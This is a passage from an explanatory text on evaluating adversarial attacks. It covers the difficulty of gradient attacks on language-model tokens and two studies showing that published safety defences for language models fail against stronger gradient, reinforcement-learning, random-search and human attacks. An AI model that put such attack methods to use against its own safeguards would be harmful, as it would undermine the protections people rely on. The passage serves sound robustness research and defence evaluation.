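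It is still hard to know when to stop looking for stronger attacks. A3 reports the best attack it finds within its own options and time limit, and the k-WTA result shows how far that attack can be from the worst case. A program like this can replace routine trial and error, but someone still has to ask which part of the defence might be making all of the program's attacks fail.

### Language models

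A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent each token, but a small step usually leads to a point that matches no token. Moving to the nearest real token may undo the step or change the loss unpredictably. A full grid search is also infeasible, because ten tokens from a list of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ combinations.

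In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether gradient-guided searches could find failures known to exist. They built cases in which a brute-force search had already found a harmful input, then ran existing attacks on them. The attacks missed most of these inputs, and the researchers concluded that the failure of such attacks was not evidence of safety. Stronger attacks have appeared since, so the share of inputs missed is out of date.

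Published defences for language models have also fared badly under stronger tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of them again with gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.
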